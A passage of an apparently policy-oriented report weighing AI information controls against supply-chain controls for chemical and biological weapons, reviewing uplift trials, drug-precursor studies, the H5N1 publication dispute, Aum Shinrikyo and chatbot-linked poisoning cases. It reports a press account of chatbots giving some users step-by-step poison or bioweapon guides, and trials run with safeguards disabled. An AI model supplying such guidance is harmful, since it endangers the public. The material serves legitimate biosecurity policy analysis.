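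Supply-chain decisions can also be hard to reverse. There are still few benchtop synthesizers, and IFP says that building screening, access controls and usage logs into them now would be far easier than adding these to thousands of machines already in laboratories. A government that concentrated on AI models first could miss that opportunity.

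## What controlled trials show about the value of information

The worked example assumed that AI raises the share of attackers with workable knowledge from 10% to 50%. Nobody has measured that increase, but researchers can measure something related with an uplift trial. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give everyone a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use AI. Because the groups are random, a large difference in results probably comes from the AI rather than from differences between the people.

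Trials need an internet-only group because someone refused by a chatbot can still search the web. In a 2023 study, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out that the study did not compare the students' results with what people could find without a chatbot.

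If people with AI do no better than people without it, a lack of information from AI isn't what holds them back, and restricting it gives little protection. Restricting it could protect more if people with AI do much better, because AI is then removing a real obstacle. The result also depends on which other obstacles the organisers leave in place. In all the trials below, the organisers either supplied the laboratory and materials or set tasks that needed neither.

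### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and had a researcher helping to lead the trial, the aim was to find out whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

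The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The organisers set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

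Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, a difference of one person is not meaningful. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of people without AI), but this gap could also plausibly be chance. It was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

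AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI users also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. Some of the people who got further might have finished if they had more than eight weeks, and a real attacker would not have that time limit.

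The five people who succeeded without AI had little experience and no teacher, and learned what they needed from the internet. Restricting AI would not have stopped them, but they could not have succeeded without the cells, DNA and equipment that the organisers supplied. A real attack would be harder, because the organisers simplified some of the work and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

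The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening. Each has a stake in one of the two kinds of control and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The representatives commented on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure of success before the work began.

### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

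Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result therefore rules out very little. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

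The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the success rate, to 2.62. The model gives about an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little. This is better evidence than the raw count of nine successes, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results.

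The model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI multiplies successful attacks by 1.32 in the worked example, a perfect information control prevents about 24% of them, while a supply-chain control that halves access to materials prevents 50%. At the top of the range, perfect information control prevents about 57%, slightly more than the supply-chain control. For novices using mid-2025 models, the trial is therefore evidence in favour of controlling materials, but it is not conclusive.

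### A pilot at Los Alamos

The other laboratory trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was much smaller. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All had internet access, and half could also use ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the three-day task, compared with one of the five without it.

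This apparently large effect could easily be luck. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A novice who doesn't know the equipment has little way to recognize such an error. The o1 version seemed to fix the problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

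Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers should stop treating statistical significance as the main aim of such studies. They argue that people vary too much, and that it is more useful to record in detail where AI helps and where it doesn't. AI developers could use these records to decide which kinds of help to restrict. But a government deciding how to divide its money between AI safeguards and DNA screening also needs an estimate of how much AI helps, and a study of ten people is too small to provide one.

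### Novices at a computer

AI makes a much bigger difference when the task is to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

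The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large improvement, though most answers remained wrong.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without AI scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. The experts worked without AI or colleagues and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

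Only ten of the 57 participants, none with a science background, also did the written and multiple-choice tests that made up six of the eight sets. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did a single coding task each. The ten alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers did not assign them at random, but each person served as their own comparison.

AI made no measurable difference on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what AI could contribute. If so, much of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from finding and explaining the right information. Restricting AI would then help most for topics where the important papers are hard to find or understand, and little where an attacker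 already has them. This evidence is tentative because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

On many of the tests, AI models working alone did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, novices with AI scored 25.3%, and experts scored 32.5%. Some participants probably rejected correct answers or asked the wrong questions. The benefit could therefore grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

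Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the participants using AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The trial is therefore evidence both that information has value and that developers withheld little of it from these users in 2025.

### Biologists writing a protocol

Anthropic ran a trial before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to the model's system card, biologists with PhDs but no weapons or defence expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Participants used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so the trial measured the help those safeguards are meant to withhold.

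The trial produced 33 protocols. The main comparison was between 12 people who used Mythos Preview and 6 who used only the internet, and the Mythos Preview group did significantly better. Another 10 people used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and AI agents wrote the remaining 5 protocols alone. The Mythos Preview group's protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and the best one made with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures.

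Differences between models in this trial are hard to interpret. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged only 5.6 failures. That group had four days and the later ones had three, which may explain the lower average, but averages for groups of about ten people also vary by chance.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with PhDs to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Such specialists therefore already have most of the information that controls would withhold, while in this trial people with slightly less expertise still fell short with AI's help.

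Anthropic designed the test itself and decided what result would count as worrying, although it set that level in advance and published the scores.

### Why the laboratory and computer results differ

| Trial | Participants | What the organisers measured | Obstacles the design removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completed laboratory tasks | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, combining the tasks |
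| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | A completed laboratory task | Obtaining materials and equipment, and some of the difficulty of getting stuck |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers and computer work | All acquisition and laboratory work |
| Anthropic | 18 biologists in the main comparison | Quality of a written protocol | All acquisition and laboratory work |

A computer test requires only a correct answer, but laboratory work also depends on many other things going right. A person who knows the answer may still contaminate the cells or misread an instrument, so a large gain in knowledge can lead to a small gain in finished work.

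The participants also differed in their experience with AI. Some in the computer trial had tested language models before. In the large laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

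Time may also matter, because the internet group in the laboratory trial had eight weeks to find what AI could explain in minutes. A slow source of information may be good enough when the laboratory work itself takes weeks.

The laboratory participants also had to find out what to do, so their results already combine AI's effects on knowledge and production. The combined gain was probably modest. Test scores seem to exaggerate how much AI increases the knowledge that leads to a finished product, at least among novices using these models. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the threefold gain from the computer trial as the increase in workable knowledge and multiply it through the model of the attack path.

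None of the trials measured the effect of controlling materials. The organisers either supplied all the materials or set tasks that required none, so the results don't show how many people would have failed to obtain them, or whether AI would have helped them do so. A direct comparison would need four groups, one for each combination of AI access (with or without) and supplies (provided or available only from sellers that screen). It would also need far more people than any trial so far.

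### Bad advice or a lack of skill

The effect in the laboratory may have been small because the participants lacked hands-on skill or because the AI gave them bad advice. Better chatbots should help if the problem was bad advice, but they may not help much if it was a lack of skill.

Participants in both the AI group and the internet group rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show physical technique. But AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes a good deal of physical skill. The models did badly on assembling DNA, often recommending the wrong sequences and supplies. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

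*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) puts more weight on the bad advice. The analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found frequent errors and reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The 2025 result is therefore a doubtful guide to the effect of today's much stronger models. The improvement in accuracy doesn't show how much larger that effect would be, because people still have to carry out the advice, and the trial found that good test scores did not carry over well to the laboratory.

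SecureBio staff also contributed to the computer trial. Another SecureBio publication, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Because the organisation consistently holds that inexperience is weak protection, a repeat of the laboratory trial by another group would be valuable. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat using 2026 models.

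AI agents could change the results again. Chan and colleagues point out that a model can do more when software lets it plan and use other tools. In Anthropic's protocol trial, however, agents working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, only slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by people using the same model.

### The case against the early evidence

In 2024, before any of these trials, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argued that the evidence did not yet support fears about AI and biological weapons. It drew partly on two controlled studies. In a RAND study of 45 people, teams with a language model did not produce significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. In the OpenAI experiment behind Walsh's simulation, the 100 participants, half biologists with PhDs and half students, likewise gained no significant benefit from GPT-4.

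The paper's criticisms of method applied to both alarming and reassuring studies. Samples were small, some developers published few details, and one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in most of the work. Kapoor and his co-authors also wanted researchers to specify which actor and AI system they were worried about, and to pay more attention to specialised biological models.

Later trials have answered some of this with internet-only comparison groups, and two put people in a real laboratory. The results partly support the critics, since impressive test scores did not lead to many more completed laboratory tasks. The whole attack path still needs study, as the paper argued, because nobody has tested acquisition.

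The critics had a weaker case for concluding that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. A small study that finds no significant effect may have missed a real one, and the later laboratory trial could have missed a doubling. The computer trial has since found a large benefit at the information stage, though with newer models. The critics' objection to drawing firm conclusions from poor evidence also applies to reassuring conclusions.

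### Trained people and chemical weapons

Both laboratory trials used novices, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of experienced biologists. This gap is serious because someone who already has hands-on skill may need only the information. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts could use AI to work in a neighbouring field. If trained people do gain more than novices, restricting information is worth more than the laboratory results suggest.

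Anthropic's work with specialists gives some support to this. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview, and the typical expert judged that it saved meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Several said it helped most in the subjects they knew least, though one warned that people may miss errors outside their own subject. In a separate test of designing RNA sequences, the model by itself scored in the top quarter of 57 skilled people. Anthropic concluded that it could notably help teams design better sequences, but the teams would still have to make and test them.

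The evidence on chemical weapons is weaker, since none of these trials tested chemistry. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on two experts in chemical weapons defence, whose findings resembled those of the biologists. Their judgement is informative, but without a comparison group, it can't show how much the model adds to an internet search. The biology results may not carry over, because making a chemical agent requires different laboratory skills. The case for restricting chemical information therefore depends mainly on expert judgement about what AI could do, with little measurement of how much it helps people.

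## What past controls and past attacks show

The organisers of the laboratory trials handed out the materials, so the trials could not show how much restricting materials helps. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the illegal drug trade, where the US government once cut off a large share of an ingredient's supply almost overnight.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

Making the main precursors of methamphetamine takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so drug makers have to divert them from legitimate trade. Until the mid-1990s, US distributors of some medicines containing one of these precursors did not have to keep records or report sales. A new law ended that exemption and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have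 provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationwide.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can study much as if they had. They compared the drug's price, purity and associated harm before and after the shutdown. It was so large and abrupt that another cause is unlikely to explain a sharp change in these measures at the same moment.

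| Measure | Change after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell by 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

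Most of these effects were temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to the small number of suppliers and expect it would be hard to repeat for drugs with more scattered sources, such as cocaine and heroin.

The result supports the argument for controlling chokepoints. When producers cannot make an ingredient themselves and few companies sell it, closing two of those companies can disrupt a national market. But producers found other sources in little more than a year, so governments have to keep looking for new sources after they close one.

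### Limits on retail sales

A shutdown on that scale is rare. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg studied a more ordinary measure in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines that illegal drug makers could use for precursors. Most of these states capped how much a customer could buy, required identification and made shops keep the products out of customers' reach, and 24 required a log of purchasers.

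The states changed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had already acted with those that had not. The 1995 study had no such comparison group, because the shutdown affected the whole country at once. The researchers estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Total domestic production fell by less, about 25%, because small laboratories declined most.

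Neither consumption nor the quality-adjusted price changed measurably. People apparently bought methamphetamine made elsewhere, and DEA evidence suggests that imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. Congress had already tightened the precursor rules four times between 1988 and 2000, and according to Dobkin and colleagues, producers responded each time by switching to sources that were still unregulated.

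Controls closer to the source had more effect. The US Department of Justice attributes a fall in Mexican methamphetamine production in 2007 and early 2008 to precursor restrictions in Mexico, and says that US availability depended directly on Mexican production. Producers in Mexico later recovered by switching to a different precursor.

### How a single attack differs from a drug business

A drug producer has to buy ingredients repeatedly, so every shortage hurts the business and every purchase risks detection. A person planning one attack may need to buy only once, and can perhaps wait out a shortage. In this respect, the drug studies probably make material controls look more effective than they would be against an attacker.

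The methamphetamine case may also make controls look less durable than they would be against someone planning an attack. The market recovered because many customers were willing to pay and many producers were searching for new ingredients and could copy whatever worked. An attacker usually has no customers to finance the search and few people to learn from, so a restriction that traffickers overcame in eighteen months might stop an attacker altogether.

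The retail laws reduced the number of laboratories but not drug consumption, since users who could no longer buy from a local laboratory could buy the finished drug from Mexico. There is no comparable market in finished chemical weapons, so an attacker who cannot make one will find it hard to buy one. The fall in the number of laboratories is therefore a closer parallel for chemical weapons than the unchanged level of consumption. Small laboratories declined most, which is encouraging because a lone attacker's workshop would resemble them more than a trafficker's plant. Still, the laws left nearly two-thirds of the laboratories operating.

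The parallel is weakest for transmissible pathogens, since a single successful acquisition could cause an epidemic.

### European rules on explosives precursors

Europe's controls on explosives precursors deal with people who may want to carry out a single attack. The first EU regulation applied from 2014, and the present one replaced it in 2021. To evaluate the first, the European Commission had consultants survey the national authorities that enforced it and the businesses subject to it. Among those who answered the question on deterrence, 88% of businesses and 83% of authorities thought the regulation had deterred misuse to a moderate or high extent. Respondents also thought it had made the chemicals less available to the public and improved the tracing of sales.

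These percentages come from the opinions of only 21 businesses and 29 authorities about deterrence. The respondents could not count the people who gave up on an attack because they could not buy a chemical. A few said the deterrent mainly affected small crimes. The Commission also found too little data to identify any trend in suspicious purchases, thefts, licence applications or penalties.

The answers are more useful as evidence about enforcement, which the respondents could observe directly. Just over half of the authorities that answered said they never checked whether licence holders still met their licence conditions. Unauthorised internet sales were the most common security concern. Seven respondents expected that terrorists might switch to other substances, the same kind of substitution that weakened the American drug laws.

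Attackers kept using home-made explosives. According to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2017), Europol still considered them a preferred terrorist weapon in 2016. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists five attacks that used them between 2015 and 2019, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. All five happened under the first regulation, so it did not stop every determined attacker, but there might have been more attacks without it. In November 2025 the Commission was still evaluating the stricter regulation that followed.

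### The dispute over H5N1 research

Nobody has measured the effects of an information control the way economists measured those of the 1995 shutdown. The best-documented attempt to restrict dangerous biological findings came in a dispute over bird flu that did not involve AI.

In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could become a pandemic threat and which changes surveillance laboratories should look for.

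Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel them, but both journals held the papers back. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

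The plan was to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. This required someone to decide who qualified, keep the details secure and stop recipients from passing them on. A World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. US laws on exports and public records also made it hard for the government to share the details selectively.

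In March, after considering the revised papers and further information about the risks and benefits, the advisory board supported publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had briefly used a law designed mainly for goods to control information, insisting that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad.

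The main weakness of the restriction was that it came too late. By the time the board objected, a conference audience had heard the central result, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. Anyone following the news also knew that the experiment had worked, which is a useful clue for another laboratory. The US government drew this lesson and issued a policy in March 2012 requiring officials to review certain federally funded projects before a paper was finished.

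Restriction can still be useful after specialists know something, because a few hundred flu researchers are a much smaller and better-known group than everyone with an internet connection. The delay kept the methods from the wider public for several months, and a workable system for sharing them selectively might have kept them restricted for longer. AI developers are now trying to build a similar system by verifying researchers before giving them fuller access.

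Publishing a method reduces the value of restricting AI but does not remove it. Many readers could not use the paper without help, and a chatbot can refuse to explain the method or help carry it out. But in the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI made no measurable difference to a virology design problem when everyone already had the key paper. A developer can control what its model explains, but journals and research funders decide much of what is available elsewhere.

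No one is known to have used the H5N1 papers in an attack. That is reassuring but doesn't settle whether publishing them was wise, because very few people have ever had both the skill to use such findings and the wish to do harm.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group with thousands of members, a lot of money and some scientists. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. It also attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, with no known deaths. The same leaders paid for the chemical and biological programmes, which makes the group an unusually good case for comparing the two.

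Controls on materials did little to stop Aum's chemical programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Aum bought chemicals and equipment through front companies that looked like ordinary businesses. A supplier who saw only one company's orders had little reason to suspect a weapons programme. Customer screening would have had to identify the group that owned the companies.

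Production problems limited the harm Aum caused. The group planned to make sarin by the tonne, but its plant leaked and never worked as intended. It made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry, the batch was impure, and the attackers had only a crude way to release it. Aum's chemists had enough skill to kill people but not to carry out the group's plans in full.

Aum's biological programme failed earlier, because the group never obtained and grew an agent that worked. Later genetic analysis showed that the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 came from a strain used in animal vaccines. Neighbours complained of a smell, but nobody recognised it as an attack until years later. The head of the biological work had graduate training in virology, but the group mostly tried to use bacteria and their toxins.

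Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible than biological ones to a group like this, and stressed how much of the work depended on tacit knowledge. This fits the usual view that money and general scientific training are not enough to make a biological weapon.

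Aum's biological programme chose an unsuitable strain and failed to understand why its process did not work, mistakes that a good adviser might have caught. If AI can give that advice, information control would have mattered more to the biological programme than to the chemical one. DNA screening would not have affected either, because the group ordered no synthetic DNA. Stricter checks on buyers would have been more relevant to the chemical programme, but Aum had the money and organisation to deceive suppliers.

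Purchase records helped after the first attack, the Matsumoto killings. Investigators used them to trace chemicals to companies linked to Aum. Residents near the group's compound had also complained of fumes, and by late 1994 tests on soil from nearby had found traces left by sarin. The authorities did not act on these warning signs in time, and the police were still preparing a raid when the group attacked the subway.

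### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. A doctor in Florida raised the alarm after suspecting anthrax in a dying patient.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, though the FBI had also relied on other evidence.

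If the FBI is right, the attacker already had the pathogen, the equipment and years of experience, so neither a chatbot's refusal nor a supplier's check on a new customer would have hindered him. US rules at the time dealt mainly with transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories. In 2002 Congress extended them to possession and required background checks on people with access. These checks are a supply-chain control designed for insiders, but they would probably clear someone with a long and respectable career.

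Aum, which carried out the subway attack, lacked a suitable pathogen and could not make up for this with money. But the letters suggest that an insider who has such a pathogen may need no organisation.

### Suspects who consulted chatbots

Since 2025, police and courts have begun to deal with people who asked chatbots about poisons. The known cases concern harm to individuals, not chemical or biological weapons that could kill many people, but they still help show who noticed the danger and what the AI contributed.

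In the best-established case, from South Korea, a Seoul court sentenced a 20-year-old woman to life in prison in August 2026 for murdering two men whose drinks she had drugged. The court also convicted her of injuring three others and acquitted her of injuring a fourth (The Korea Times, *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks*, 2026). She said she had only meant to put the men to sleep. Police found that she had asked ChatGPT whether the drugs could be dangerous, and they treated the questions as evidence that she intended to kill (The Korea Herald, *Suspect used ChatGPT in planning drug killings*).

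Shin reports in *Motel killer gets life sentence as court rejects claim of self-defense* that the court found the defendant did not seem to recognise the specific risk of death at first, but came to understand it through "ChatGPT and other sources" as she drugged more people. The finding establishes that the chatbot contributed to her knowledge, but not that she would not have learned of the risk without it.

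Neither kind of control had much chance of preventing these deaths. The drugs were sedatives from her own prescription, so she had already passed the check on who can buy them. A worried patient might have asked the same questions, and a truthful safety warning would give a patient and a poisoner the same information. Police discovered the conversations while investigating the killings. No supplier or AI company is reported to have raised the alarm.

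An arrest can establish little, as a case in North Carolina shows. The Independent's *Woman used ChatGPT to research deadly drugs before trying to poison husband* reported in October 2025 that police had charged a woman with attempted murder after her husband went to them, and alleged that she had used ChatGPT to research poisons. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence.

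The husband has since sued OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. He alleges the chatbot helped his wife plan a poisoning after she presented her questions as self-protection. No court has ruled on the allegation. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave the police information for their investigation, but the reports do not show that the company noticed anything before the husband did.

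Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazilian authorities, and that police in Brazil arrested a man in June 2026. Police allege that he had discussed killing his son and other people and had searched for information about poisons. He denies intending to kill anyone, and his lawyer says the conversations were not serious. He left custody in August, and prosecutors had not formally charged him when the article was published.

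Police there were still waiting for laboratory tests on substances from his home. They had the messages he sent but not ChatGPT's replies, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had helped, refused or tried to dissuade him. The case is therefore some evidence that account monitoring can alert police to a possible threat, but it can't be used to judge uplift.

AI companies have reported several other users in 2026, though for threats of shooting or other violence. One man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI pleaded guilty in Florida to charges that included written threats to kill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. Such messages are easier to judge than a question about toxicity because the user states a target or an intention, but a company still has to decide when to involve the police. British Columbia is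 suing OpenAI for not warning police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose account the company had allegedly identified eight months before the attack.

Companies can also close an account without telling anyone outside the company. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received step-by-step guides. Employees thought high school biology students could follow the guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

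The figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Some of the users may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards, and these accounts don't establish that any of them tried to make what they asked about. But if the companies do not pass on even the most worrying cases, a person banned from one chatbot can continue with another.

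### What a handful of cases cannot prove

People made poisons long before chatbots existed. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists American cases involving the toxin ricin from 2003 onwards, including letters to the White House and the Senate. Some came to light almost by accident. In 2008 a man went to hospital with breathing problems about a week before ricin was found in his Las Vegas hotel room. In 2011 the authorities found a coffee can of ricin in an Ohio man's foreclosed home, and he admitted he had made it ten years earlier.

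These older cases are a reason not to read too much into the newer ones. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so some poisoners would consult one even if it gave them no advantage over a search engine or a library. Police can also recover chatbot records, which makes the chatbot's role easy to see. To show that AI has increased the danger, researchers would need evidence that poisonings have become more common or more lethal than they would have been without it.

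The record also leaves out the people whom controls stopped. Someone who abandons a plan because a supplier asks too many questions or a chatbot refuses to help leaves no crime to investigate. The Ohio man went undetected for ten years, and others may never have been discovered. Known cases therefore give a poor estimate of how often either control succeeds or fails.

Large attacks are so rare that even a long period without one proves little about whether a control works. Suppose one serious attack would happen every ten years on average without a new control, and that the control halves this rate. The chance of no attack in 20 years would be about 14% without the control and 37% with it. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be only modest evidence that the control works, and attackers, technology and policing would all have changed over that time.

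The absence of any known weapon made from synthetic DNA has the same limitation. If such attacks happened once every seven years on average, there would still be about a 6% chance of none in 20 years. Their absence makes a much higher past rate unlikely, but it is weak evidence about the future if AI changes who can carry one out.

Aum's two programmes are also a single case. The biological programme might have been deadly with a better microbiologist, and a more observant supplier might have exposed the chemical one. The history is most reliable as evidence of which obstacles real attackers met and got past. Suppliers and AI developers could add to this evidence by publishing how many orders they refuse and accounts they close over suspected weapons work, and whatever investigators later learn about the people involved.

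## How long each control can hold

How long a control lasts may matter as much as how well it works today. The 1995 shutdown held back methamphetamine producers for little more than a year, until they found other sources. Controls on AI and DNA could lose their effect in a similar way. Restricting one company's chatbot achieves much less once people can download a similarly capable model, as does checking DNA orders once people can make the DNA themselves.

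### What a developer gives up by publishing a model

The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently gives up the means to monitor, update or withdraw a model when it publishes the model's weights.

The last chance to fix a problem is therefore just before release. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Two weeks may be enough to find some problems, but any discovered later will remain in every copy already downloaded.

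Open release also has benefits. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

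Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in the period, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models to find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This is a lenient test of whether one model has caught up with another. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

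The true gap may be larger still. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. But it notes that private testers often run open models through outside services, which may make the models look worse than they are.

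A lag in general ability may not match the lag in biology or chemistry, because an average can hide large differences between skills. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how large these differences can be. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. These are some of its scores alongside those of two closed models.

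| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
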